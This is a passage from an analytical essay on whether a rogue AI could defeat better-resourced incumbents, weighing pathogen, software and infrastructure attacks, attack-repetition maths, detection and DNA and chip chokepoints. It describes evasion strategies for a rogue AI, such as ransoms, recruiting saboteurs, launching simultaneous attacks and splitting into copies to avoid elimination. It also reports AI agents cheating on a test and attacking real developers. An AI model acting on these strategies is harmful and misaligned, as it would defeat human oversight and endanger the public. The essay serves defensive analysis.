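Money would be more useful, because it can buy equipment and human labor. CyberScoop reports that the median ransom paid in 2025 to hackers who locked up a victim's data was almost $140,000, and that 69% of victims refused to pay. At those rates, collecting $100 million would take about 700 payments and 2,300 victims. A few large companies would probably pay much more than the median, so the real number might be far smaller. A rogue AI could plausibly afford a program as large as Aum Shinrikyo's, but it would have to commit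 many crimes, and each would give investigators evidence.

The most valuable targets would be the incumbent AIs. A rogue AI that took control of them would gain some of the majority's resources, and the majority would lose them. Many incumbents may be copies of a few models, so a trick that works on one might work on millions. This is the only kind of digital attack that could turn a 99 to 1 disadvantage into a nearly even fight. The incumbents can reduce the danger by having several independently built models check one another and by keeping verified copies of each model to restore.

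Without that kind of success, an attack confined to computers cannot give a rogue AI lasting control. It can destroy data and stop services, but people can restore both, and it kills few people directly unless the software controls dangerous equipment. It also does not give the AI power stations, chip factories or anyone to repair its servers. Maximizing digital damage could even harm the AI itself, since an AI that runs on stolen servers needs the same networks as everyone else.

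## Sabotage of infrastructure

Physical attacks on electricity, communications and computing might do more lasting harm than attacks on software, because rebuilding a wrecked power station can take a year or more, while people can restore deleted data from a backup within days. But physical attacks require people or machines at the target, which an AI running on stolen servers does not have. Most of the evidence on costs comes from Russia's war against Ukraine and Iran's strikes on the Gulf states in March 2026. Both attackers were states with armies, so a late rogue AI would probably be less successful.

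### Attack drones and interceptors

The Shahed is an Iranian drone that explodes on its target, and Russia now builds its own version. The think tank CSIS put the price of a Shahed at about $35,000 in *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*. About 90% of the Shaheds that Russia launched between September 2022 and December 2024 failed to reach their targets, so Russia spent about $350,000 on drones for each target it struck.

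These figures are rough. Phenomenal World (2026) says analysts estimate Shahed prices unscientifically, and published estimates range from $20,000 to $80,000. CSIS could not separate real Shaheds from cheap decoys, so the real ones may get through more often than the data suggest.

The cost of stopping a Shahed varies far more. The next table assumes that one shot is enough. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Counter-UAS* gives the price of the guidance kit, and Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives the price of the Sting, a small Ukrainian drone that intercepts other drones.

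| Interceptor | Price | Cost ratio against a $35,000 drone |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | over $3 million | over 85 |
| AIM-9X missile | just over $1 million | about 30 |
| Laser guidance kit for a small rocket | $15,000 to $20,000 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | 0.07 |

Defending against cheap drones can cost less than the attack if the defender uses interceptor drones. People who think cheap drones have made defense hopeless are usually thinking of the Patriot, in the first row. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones in 2025, at a cost of about $1.9 billion. Firing a Patriot at each would have cost $162 billion and used up 90 years of production at the 2025 rate. Firing a Sting interceptor drone at each would have cost $135 million. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies could make up to 1,000 interceptor drones a day, and in February interceptor drones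 made 70% of the Shahed interceptions in the Kyiv region.

So a very high cost ratio may only mean that the defender hasn't yet built the right defense. Ukraine could fire 13 Stings at every Shahed and still spend less than Russia, although this excludes the cost of radars and crews. Stings also can't stop ballistic missiles. Ukraine used about 700 of the most advanced Patriot missiles in four winter months, more than the manufacturer made in all of 2025.

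The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, published a different objection to such comparisons, that they leave out the attacks that defenses deter. The price of a long-range interceptor also pays for keeping enemy bombers away. The incumbents would presumably own such defenses for other reasons, so only the extra ones they bought because of a rogue AI should count toward the cost ratio.

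With the $10 million budget assumed in earlier examples, the AI could buy about 285 Shahed drones, roughly as many as Russia launched every two days in 2025. If 90% failed, the AI would hit about 28 targets.

A surprise attack can do much more damage for its cost. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked five Russian airbases with 117 small drones that cost about $117,000 in total. By Just Security's figures, they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft worth over $7 billion, a damage ratio of about 60,000. US officials thought Ukraine had hit only about half that many aircraft. The price of the drones also doesn't include the year and a half of planning or the people who carried out the attack. Russia would be harder to surprise in the same way again.

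### Ukraine's electricity

Before the full-scale invasion of 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that it could turn up or down as needed. According to *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025), a report by the International Energy Agency, the country lost 19 GW in the first year to occupation and attack. After more strikes in spring 2024, it had 12 GW left. Crews restored 3 GW before the next winter, and the government expected a total of 17.6 GW by October 2025, almost enough for a cold winter's peak demand of 18 GW.

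Then Russia intensified its attacks. In September 2025, 19 drones badly damaged a power station that Ukraine had only recently rebuilt. That winter, available capacity fell below 10 GW, as Aris (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s energy future hinges on reform as war damage tops $88bn*. About half of Kyiv's apartment blocks lost heating while temperatures fell to minus 20°C.

Repair times depend on what the attacker has damaged. In November 2026 more than 203,000 families around Kyiv lost power, and repairs were taking four days (Mukhina, *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv*, 2026). Power stations take much longer to repair. Many that Russia hit that autumn would stay offline until at least the next summer, according to *Russian Strikes Will Keep Many Ukrainian Power Plants Offline Into Next Summer* (EconoTimes, 2026). Russia also strikes again before crews can catch up.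 Ukraine's energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes on the energy sector between September and late November (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026).

The World Bank puts Ukraine's losses in energy and mining at $88.2 billion. The roughly 69,000 attack drones that Russia launched from late 2022 through 2025 cost $2.4 billion at CSIS's price. The 4,300 or so missiles it fired through 2024 add $4.3 billion if they cost $1 million each. The damage ratio is then about 13. This estimate is crude because Russia aimed many of these weapons at other targets, fired more missiles in 2025, and occupied some power stations. But even a ratio ten times higher would be far below the 66,000 or more for the September 11 attacks.

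The cost of rebuilding is stronger evidence that attackers have an advantage. Officials estimated in 2024 that restoration would cost about $1 billion per gigawatt, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Needs $91B to Fix Energy System Over Next 10 Years*. Suppose the 19 drones that hit the rebuilt station knocked out half a gigawatt. Those drones cost about $700,000, so repairs would cost about 750 times as much. If nine in ten of the drones launched failed, the attack cost about $7 million, and repairs would cost about 75 times as much. Other attacks have been much more expensive. The head of DTEK, Ukraine's largest power company, said that one station had faced dozens of drones, 25 cruise missiles and six or seven ballistic missiles. At $1 million per missile, that attack cost over $30 million, and restoring half a gigawatt would cost about 15 times as much.

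Ukraine also spends less than half as much on its military as Russia does. Ukraine has relied heavily on allies and imported electricity, and its people have suffered badly, but after more than four years its grid still works for part of most days. Incumbents with 99 times the attacker's resources would be in a much stronger position.

### Data centers and cables

In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company. Another drone damaged a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, when it landed near the building (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies divide each region into zones that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that the usual backup plans failed because the strikes disabled two of the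 three zones in the Emirates at once.

Customers who could move their work further away recovered quickly. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem migrated overnight and got back online, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Stuck With Months of Repairs After Drone Strikes On Data Centers*. The news site EnterpriseAM moved to another region and restored its missing data from its own computers. But six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, as Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*.

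If Shaheds failed as often as Russia's do, hitting three sites with them would cost about $1 million. AWS waived an estimated $150 million in charges for March alone, so the damage ratio was at least 150. But the waived charges were less than 0.1% of the $220 billion Amazon had committed to infrastructure for 2026. Protecting the data would also have been cheap. Cloud storage costs about two cents per gigabyte a month, so a company with 100 terabytes could keep a second copy on another continent for about $2,000 a month. Spare servers that can take over immediately cost more.

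Undersea cables are a weaker example of the attacker's advantage. The cable industry repairs 150 to 200 faults a year, most of them accidents involving fishing or anchors, and keeps ships ready for the work. When several cables failed in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted its traffic, and customers mostly noticed slower connections. Power cables are harder to replace. Estlink 2, which carries electricity between Finland and Estonia, failed on December 25, 2024, and returned to service in June 2025 after repairs that its operators had expected to cost €50 million to €60 million. Estonia still had electricity throughout the outage. Finnish prosecutors blamed a passing tanker, but a court ruled that Finland had no jurisdiction and did not settle whether the damage was deliberate.

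| Target | Cost of attack | Cost of defense | Damage | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power system | About $7 billion, including strikes on other targets | $2,500 to over $3 million per interceptor | $88 billion | Days for local networks, many months for power stations |
| AWS in the Gulf | About $1 million | About $2,000 a month for a distant copy of 100 terabytes | Over $150 million | Over six months for AWS, one night for some customers |
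| Estlink 2 | Unknown, and possibly an accident | Spare capacity and naval patrols, at unknown cost | At least €50 million | Six months |

### Repair as a form of defense

An attack's damage depends on how long the outage lasts and how many people have no alternative. For example, an attacker might spend $350,000 to disable a site whose customers together lose $1 million for each day without service.

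| Preparation | Days until repair | Customers who lose service | Losses | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare parts | 365 | All | $365 million | about 1,000 |
| Spare parts in stock | 4 | All | $4 million | 11 |
| Spare parts and other supply routes | 4 | 10% | $400,000 | 1.1 |
| The same, with faster crews | 1 | 10% | $100,000 | 0.3 |

The attack succeeds in every row, but in the last one the attacker spends more than three times what the customers lose. The table leaves out the cost of the broken equipment, which the owner must replace in any case. The attack would still help an attacker who wants to drain the defender's budget, but it would be a poor use of money for one who wants chaos or a ransom.

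Another advantage of spare parts over armor is that the defender doesn't have to guess where the attack will come. If a country has 1,000 important sites and protecting each costs $5 million, protecting them all costs $5 billion. A set of spare equipment might also cost $5 million, but crews can take it to any site. If the attacker can afford 28 hits, the defender needs only 28 sets, which cost $140 million. This reduces the ratio of the defender's cost to the attacker's from 500 to 14.

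Stocks of spare equipment can run out, however. Ukrainian energy companies had no reserves of critical equipment left by January 2026, according to *Request for help from the embassy January 2026* (2026). The defender therefore needs to replace equipment as fast as the attacker destroys it. Ukraine couldn't, but incumbents who own nearly all the world's factories probably could if they had prepared the production lines beforehand.

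Recovery can take less than a day if the equipment survives. An accidental blackout on April 28, 2025 cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, and operators had restored nearly all of it by the next morning.

Building many small power sources also makes attacks less worthwhile. The Kyiv School of Economics, whose report Aris describes, recommends this for Ukraine, along with backup equipment and faster repairs. If one hit costs $350,000, an attacker might disable a 1 GW power station with one hit, but would need $35 million to disable the same capacity spread across a hundred 10 MW generators.

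*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) applies similar reasoning to the computers that run AI. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient, partly to deter conflict with rival states. The same preparations would also help against a rogue AI.

### What an AI without a body would need

Getting ordinary parts would probably not be the main obstacle. CSIS cites a finding that over 80% of the critical electronics in Shahed drones were linked to Western suppliers, despite sanctions, and often arrived through intermediaries. But a rogue AI would have to hire or deceive people to assemble, store and move a weapon.

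Criminals and governments already recruit saboteurs online. In March 2024 a group of men burned a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine, after the Russian mercenary group Wagner recruited their organizer over the internet. The fire did about £1 million of damage, and the organizer received a 17-year sentence. An AI could recruit people the same way and talk to thousands of candidates at once. However, low-paid recruits tend to get caught, and a campaign needs many of them. If 100 helpers each have a 2% chance of going to the police, the chance that at least one does is 87%. The helpers might know little about the AI, but investigators could trace their messages and payments.

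If a rogue AI could take over drones, vehicles or factory robots through a software flaw, it would not need to buy them or recruit human operators, who might report it to the police. But it could only use machines that were already near a target, and after the first attack their owners could disconnect the rest. If robots became more common, the AI would have more machines to hijack, but the incumbents would also have far more machines for making repairs.

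### When both sides lose power

Unlike a pathogen, a blackout can stop the rogue AI's machines as well as everyone else's. Suppose the incumbents have 99 units of computing power and the rogue AI has one. A blackout that stops half of each side's computers leaves 49.5 units against 0.5, so the incumbents' lead is still 99 to 1. If the rogue AI keeps all its machines running, the lead falls to about 50 to 1. To match the incumbents, it would have to stop 98 of their 99 units without losing any of its own, and then prevent repairs.

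A blackout hurts the incumbents more than the AI if the AI has prepared for it. A thousand AI chips need only a megawatt or two, which a large generator can supply, while the incumbents must keep whole cities warm. Blackouts in Kyiv also cut off water and heat, which an AI doesn't need to survive. The emergency would occupy people and aligned AIs that might otherwise be looking for the rogue AI, and it could shut down the systems they use to search. The law might also slow the incumbents. Christian points out that some banks and government agencies in the Gulf had to wait out the AWS failure because they could not legally move their data abroad.

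Sabotage hurts the AI more if it runs on other people's machines, because the owners decide which computers to switch back on and can check them first. Generators need fuel, which the authorities would ration. If networks fail, the AI also loses contact with its other copies, its money and its helpers. If it had copies in ten places, each with an even chance of losing power, at least one would almost certainly keep running, but that copy could not replace a failed chip by itself. It would lack *self-sufficiency*, the ability to keep itself powered, supplied with chips and repaired without human labor. The incumbents have the crews and factories to rebuild, so their advantage matters more the longer the damage lasts.

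A rogue AI that wants to survive therefore has reason to prefer a short, local blackout away from its own hardware, but this would leave most of the incumbents unaffected. An AI that only wants destruction might accept a long, global blackout, but it would have to do enough damage before its own hardware stopped.

### Which attacks best support the first premise

Premise 1 of the bypass argument requires an attack that takes far more resources to defend against than to mount. The estimates for the three domains compare as follows.

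| Attack | Cost ratio | Does the defense work against later attacks? | What happens after a success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | 5,000 to 4 million | Mostly, for clean air and respirators | The disease spreads by itself, and the deaths are permanent |
| Software exploits | About 43 with automatic updates, 400 to 40,000 by hand | Only against the same flaws, unless a proof rules out a whole class | Malicious code may spread, but people can restore systems from backups |
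| Sabotage of infrastructure | 0.07 to over 85 for stopping a drone, about 15 to 750 for rebuilding a power station | Partly, since attacks use up interceptors and spare parts | The damage mostly stays local, and people repair it in days to years |

Pathogens support the premise best, since even their lowest ratio is higher than any in the last row. Software comes second, mainly because of machines that people update by hand. Infrastructure supports it least. Its highest ratio, 750, exceeds 99 to 1, but at that rate an AI with $10 million would cause $7.5 billion in repair costs, which the incumbents could easily pay.

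The comparison somewhat understates how expensive infrastructure attacks are to defend against, because the pathogen figures cover protecting everyone in advance and the power station figures cover repairs after a single attack. Shielding every important site in the world beforehand would cost far more. But the incumbents can leave much of that work until after an attack, which they cannot do with a pandemic because later spending would not reverse the deaths.

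Sabotage could still make a pandemic worse. Air filters, disinfecting lamps and vaccine factories all need electricity, so the incumbents would have to protect their power supply as part of their defense against disease. Reusable respirators work without electricity, so they are worth stockpiling even where the air is already clean.

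## Whether the attacker needs to succeed only once

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the hotel in Brighton where Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. The IRA warned afterwards that "we have only to be lucky once", whereas the government would have to be lucky always. Security experts often say the same about hacking. *Tipping the Scales* (Withers 2025) gives the standard view that defenders must protect a vast number of targets while attackers "need only succeed once". Premise 4 of the bypass argument is the same claim about a late rogue AI, and under premise 3 the AI can keep trying.

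### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another. All *n* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, ten attempts give the attacker a 10% chance, 69 give it even odds, 100 give it 63%, and 300 give it 95%. Lohn points out that if AI lets attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders have to make each attempt ten times less likely to work to keep the rate of break-ins the same.

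Money and time limit how often a weak attacker can try. If a serious attempt at a pathogen costs $10 million, an AI that has stolen $100 million gets ten attempts. If the incumbents need two years to clean the air in most buildings and the AI can try once a month, it gets 24 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 21%. Software exploits are cheap enough to try thousands of times, but breaking into one company would not defeat the incumbents. So the attacks an AI could repeat most often are mostly not those that might need only one success.

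### Each attempt is a chain

An *attack chain* is the series of stages an attacker must complete for an attack to succeed. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense Informed by Analysis of Adversary Campaigns*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defense company Lockheed Martin divided a computer intrusion into seven stages, from choosing a target to acting on the attacker's final goal. Stopping any one stage stops the attack. They concluded that persistent attackers have no built-in advantage over defenders.

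If an attack has five independent stages and the attacker has a 50% chance at each, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time, but an attacker who tries 100 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If the defenders cut the attacker's chance at each stage to 25%, a single attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to 9%. Moderate improvements at every stage can therefore make up for a large number of attempts.

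The same multiplication helps an attacker that becomes more reliable. AISI tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished it in six of ten. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, the model's success rate per step would have risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%. A long chain therefore protects much less against a very capable AI than the example with five coin flips suggests.

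These simulated networks were easy targets, however, because they were small, the model started with access to them, and nobody was defending them. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) added an AI defender to networks that an AI attacker had previously taken over completely, and the attacker's success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 55%.

### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

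AISI's simulated networks also don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. The formula for repeated attempts likewise assumes that failure has no consequences for the attacker. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, objected that an intruder leaves many signs of its presence, and the defender needs to notice only one of them to start responding. Someone is more likely to notice a larger intrusion. A 2022 presentation by the security company Splunk reversed the old saying, stating that attackers have to get everything right and defenders only have to detect them once.

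The Mythos results show how many chances a defender might have. The model completed an average of 22 steps in the first set of runs, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18. If each step had a 5% chance of alerting a defender, the chance of an alert would be 60% over 18 steps and 81% over all 32.

Suppose that after each failure the incumbents find and eliminate the attacker with probability *q*. The attacker gets another try only if it fails and also escapes, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Adding up its chances of succeeding on the first try, the second, the third and so on gives

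*p* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*)

If *p* is 1% and *q* is 20%, the attacker's overall chance of success is about 5%, however many attempts it planned. On average, it would make fewer than five attempts before it succeeded or was stopped.

| Chance of elimination after each failure | Overall chance if each attempt succeeds 1% of the time | Overall chance if each attempt succeeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
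| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 5% | 36% |
| 50% | 2% | 18% |

The table is for an attacker with unlimited attempts. Defenders who stop 99% of attacks but never catch the attacker will eventually lose. A 1% chance of catching it after each failure cuts its overall chance of success to about half. Catching it matters less if it couldn't have tried many times. For an AI that can make only ten attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, a 20% chance of being caught after each failure lowers its overall chance from 10% to 4%.

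Eliminating an AI is much harder than noticing it. In AISI's July 2026 incident, staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of an alarm about data leaving a test system. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then shut down all the tests that were running, so the exposure of one agent ended the others' runs too. AISI could do this because it owned the computers. If an AI were running on stolen servers, the incumbents would first have to work out who had attacked them and where the other copies were. Police arrested the Brighton bomber the year after his attack, but the IRA went on attacking into the 1990s.

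Some failed attacks are also hard for defenders to notice. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed, but the cult was still free to attack the Tokyo subway in 1995. A reasonable guess for *q* might therefore be much lower for a failed biological attack than for a failed intrusion into a network that aligned AIs monitor constantly.

An AI that needs to stay hidden has to be lucky every time, whereas the IRA said it had to be lucky only once. Lohn notes that an attacker who wants to remain inside a system may have to succeed repeatedly as defenders discover and expel it. If the incumbents had a 10% chance each month of finding a hidden AI, even in months when it attacked nobody, it would have only an 8% chance of going undetected for two years.

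### When attempts are not independent

Both formulas also assume that *p* stays the same from one attempt to the next. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 contests between AI attackers and AI defenders, ten each on simulated business and military networks. The attackers broke into the business network all ten times. On the military network, the defenders won or forced a stalemate all ten times. Neither the known hacking group the attackers imitated nor the choice between two defending models made a difference.

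The attackers succeeded in half the contests overall, but if each contest had been an independent coin flip, such a clean split would happen only about twice in a million times. Someone who knew only the average would have estimated a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten attempts on the military network. All ten failed, because whatever stopped the first attempt also stopped the rest. Each contest lasted about six hours, and in earlier tests an AI with no opponent had needed about 48 hours to take over a military network, so the attackers might have done better with more time. Balassone and colleagues doubt it, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating the same scans.

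This is encouraging for the defenders of a strong target, but an attacker that can choose its target would have attacked the business network from the start.

If the incumbents are more capable, the attacker's attempts may all fail together, depending on how much the two sides' knowledge of attack methods overlaps. Lohn imagines a superior AI defender that has found and blocked a million ways to attack, and an inferior attacker that has found a thousand. If both found their methods at random from the same two million, about 500 of the attacker's would still work. If the defender found everything the attacker did and more, none would work, and trying all thousand would not improve the attacker's chances.

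Hutchins and colleagues argue that repetition hurts the attacker, because intruders reuse tools to save money and defenders can study every failure. They illustrate this with three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders block an attack at delivery and discover a previously unknown exploit inside it. In March the attacker gets past the updated delivery defenses but reuses the exploit, which the defenders now know. By June the defenders can detect and block the attack at nearly every stage.

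Suppose the attacker starts with a 1% chance and each failure teaches the defenders enough to cut its next chance by a tenth. Its overall chance then stays below 10%, even if it tries forever and nobody catches it. But the attacker can learn from its failures too. If each failure instead raises its next chance by a tenth, it reaches a 50% overall chance after 22 attempts, compared with 69 if nobody learns. The defenders have more AIs to study each attack and can share the lesson with one another, so they should usually learn faster. Lohn gives hardware flaws as an exception, since defenders may know about them and still be unable to fix them.

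An AI could avoid both capture and the defenders' learning by launching all its attacks at once. With 100 attacks that each have a 1% chance of success, its overall chance would return to 63%, compared with 5% if it attacked one at a time and faced a 20% risk of elimination after each failure. This is probably the best response to the argument that failures expose the attacker, but preparing the attacks could expose it too. If preparing each attack has a 1% chance of giving away the whole plan, the AI has only a 37% chance of getting 100 attacks ready in secret, which lowers its overall chance to 23%. The best number to prepare would be 69, for a chance of 25%. Beyond that, the added risk of exposure would outweigh the added chance of success. The AI must also commit resources to every attack in advance and cannot correct a mistake that they all share.

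The formula with *q* treats the attacker as a single system that the incumbents can remove. If an AI instead splits into ten groups of copies, each with the 5% overall chance of success calculated above, and catching one group reveals nothing about the rest, the chance that at least one group succeeds is 39%. But each group needs its own servers and money, and completely separate groups couldn't teach one another.

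The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did share what they learned. According to Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate the incident, they took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked across the whole test they were taking. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that the agent that created their message board was running low on computing budget and handed its work to a successor that had more. One copy's lessons can therefore remain useful to others after it stops running. But the agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and investigators used such messages to reconstruct what they had done. Sharing lessons makes copies more dangerous but also easier to trace to one another. Investigators would have a harder time with a real rogue AI, because they would lack the transcripts that OpenAI had of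 its own agents.

### Layered defense

Most targets have several routes in, each with several layers of defense. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) multiplies probabilities across both layers and routes in one formula. An attacker gets through a route only by passing every layer, and fails overall only by failing on every route. If each of three layers lets through 10% of attacks, an attack on that route succeeds 0.1% of the time. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 9.5%. These figures are illustrative, not measured.

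Adding layers of defense to one route barely reduces the overall risk if another route is much easier. In one of the Cloud Security Alliance's examples, an attacker has a one in a billion chance of getting data by attacking a well-protected database, but about a one in 2,200 chance of getting it through an employee's personal computer. Making the database a thousand times safer would leave the overall risk practically unchanged.

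This protection also depends on the layers failing independently. If there is a 1% chance that a shared fault disables all three layers at once, an attack on one route succeeds 1.1% of the time, 11 times as often as before. For example, a power cut would stop both the air filters and the disinfecting lamps used to protect against disease. Similarly, aligned AIs that check one another's work may be only one layer if they are copies of the same model. Defenders can also benefit when routes have something in common, because a single measure, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, may close many of them at once.

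### The single domain theorem

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which Otto and SammyDMartin posted in July 2025, describes a "Swiss cheese model" of layered defense, in which an attack gets through only if the holes in every layer line up. In the essay's invented example, an AI that manages logistics passes its alignment tests while hiding its real goal. Separate monitoring systems detect its odd network traffic and heavy use of computing power, and people isolate it before it can do serious harm.

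According to the single domain theorem, the whole defense fails if it loses even one domain that is sufficient for takeover. This is true by definition, because "sufficient" already means that whoever wins the domain takes over. The theorem doesn't depend on how diseases, software or AIs work, so we can't use it to determine whether a rogue AI would win.

The theorem is still a useful warning against averaging defenses across domains. If success in one domain is enough for the attacker to win, the incumbents cannot make up for weakness there by being strong in the others. Perfectly secure software, for example, would not protect anyone from a biological virus. But the theorem is not an argument against layering defenses within a domain, such as using clean air, quick tests and respirators against disease, or against defenses that work across domains. Finding the AI's servers and switching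 them off, for instance, would stop both its pathogens and its exploits.

The essay's example is an AI that escapes, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Although all this falls under one domain, it is an attack chain of at least four stages, and the incumbents could break it at any of them.

The number of domains where a win would be enough for takeover matters more than the number where the AI might win something. If the AI had an independent 5% chance in each of five domains, it would have a 23% chance of winning at least one. If winning were enough in only one of the five, its chance of takeover would be 5%, and if it were enough in none, the chance would be zero. The dispute is therefore about whether a weak attacker could win in any domain where winning would get it what it wants.

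## Guarding chokepoints or hardening every target

The incumbents can try to stop cheap attacks near their source or make them fail on arrival. *Chokepoint interdiction* means stopping attacks at the few places every attacker must pass, such as suppliers of DNA or computing power. *Universal hardening* means making every potential target resistant, whoever the attacker is, for example by filtering the air in every building. If either strategy worked soon enough, Premise 2 of the bypass argument (that the incumbents will not close off every cheap attack in time) would be false.

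### What each strategy costs

The cost of interdiction grows with the number of gateways, while the cost of hardening grows with the number of targets. The world has just over 700 known suppliers of synthetic DNA. If checking customers and orders cost each of them $1 million a year, which is only a guess, ten years of screening would cost $7 billion. By the earlier estimate, protecting everyone against airborne disease would cost $500 billion to $2 trillion, or roughly 70 to 290 times as much.

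Interdiction takes this little effort only while there are few gateways. Laboratories can now buy benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA on the spot. If inspectors had to visit every machine, the work would grow with the number of laboratories. But if the machines run only with approval, their manufacturers are still the gateway, and there are far fewer manufacturers than laboratories.

Automation can also make hardening cheaper. At the prices assumed earlier for software, automatically updating a thousand computers costs as much as updating one by hand.

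### When some gateways stay open

A chokepoint gives no protection against an attacker who knows a way around it. If 699 of 700 suppliers screen their orders and the attacker knows which one doesn't, the other 699 make no difference. Hardening fails more gradually. In the earlier outbreak example, defenses covering half of all contacts still cut infections in the tenth round of transmission from about 59,000 to about 100.

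Attackers rarely know exactly which gateways are open, and defenders can try to keep it that way. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) aim for more than 80% of DNA companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and for 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by then. They also want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through.

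If the world meets these targets, 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those recognize a dangerous one, so an order sent to a random company fails 72% of the time. But if a failed order has no consequences for the attacker, ten orders have a 96% chance of getting at least one through. If each failed order instead leads the police to the attacker half the time, the overall chance falls to 44%, however many orders the attacker planned. How well screening works therefore depends heavily on whether somebody investigates refused orders.

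Chokepoints work best against careless or impatient people, who may give up after one refusal. A capable AI is close to the worst case for this defense, because it could study every supplier in the world before approaching any.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis is an attractive chokepoint, particularly against an AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes it as the point where a digital sequence becomes physical material. An AI can do any amount of design work on a stolen server, but it eventually needs a company or a machine to make the DNA.

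The White House issued a DNA screening policy on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with government-tested software, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that an approved screener has not authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

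| | Who has to comply | Status | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and the suppliers who want their business | In full force from October 2027 | Loss of funding, and up to five years without access to more |
| European Union | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption likely in 2027 | Up to 5% of annual global revenue |
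| United Kingdom | Nobody, since the guidance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 | None |

The US policy leaves out privately funded buyers. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Suppliers who sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to cover the whole market by combining two bipartisan bills. In June, scientists, technologists and former White House officials made a similar demand in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

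Coverage is much thinner in the rest of the world. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of the 700 or so known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That is under 10% of companies, though probably a much larger share of sales, because many of the biggest suppliers belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen. But in one test, a fictitious organization with no laboratory placed suspicious orders with 38 suppliers, and 36 filled them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry group.

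Market forces could either discourage or encourage screening. Zakaria and colleagues worry that suppliers who skip it can offer lower prices and faster delivery, and so attract the customers other suppliers would question. Mehta and Hopkins are more hopeful. American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world's purchases, so a law covering every company that sells to them might reach about half of all orders worldwide. That would help a lot against a clumsy attacker, but less against an AI that looks for the least careful supplier, because it could search the other half of the market.

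Biosecurity experts seem to see the new US policy on synthetic DNA as a useful but partial defense. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only within the United States and does not cover benchtop machines already in use. She also worries that it leaves open other ways of making a pathogen.

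### Controlling chips and model weights

The AI itself is an earlier gateway. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips the way they treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a license naming the chips and their recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometers by measuring signal delays, and shut itself down if it is in the wrong country. It could also stop working unless it regularly received a fresh authorization, or connect only to other chips on an approved list.

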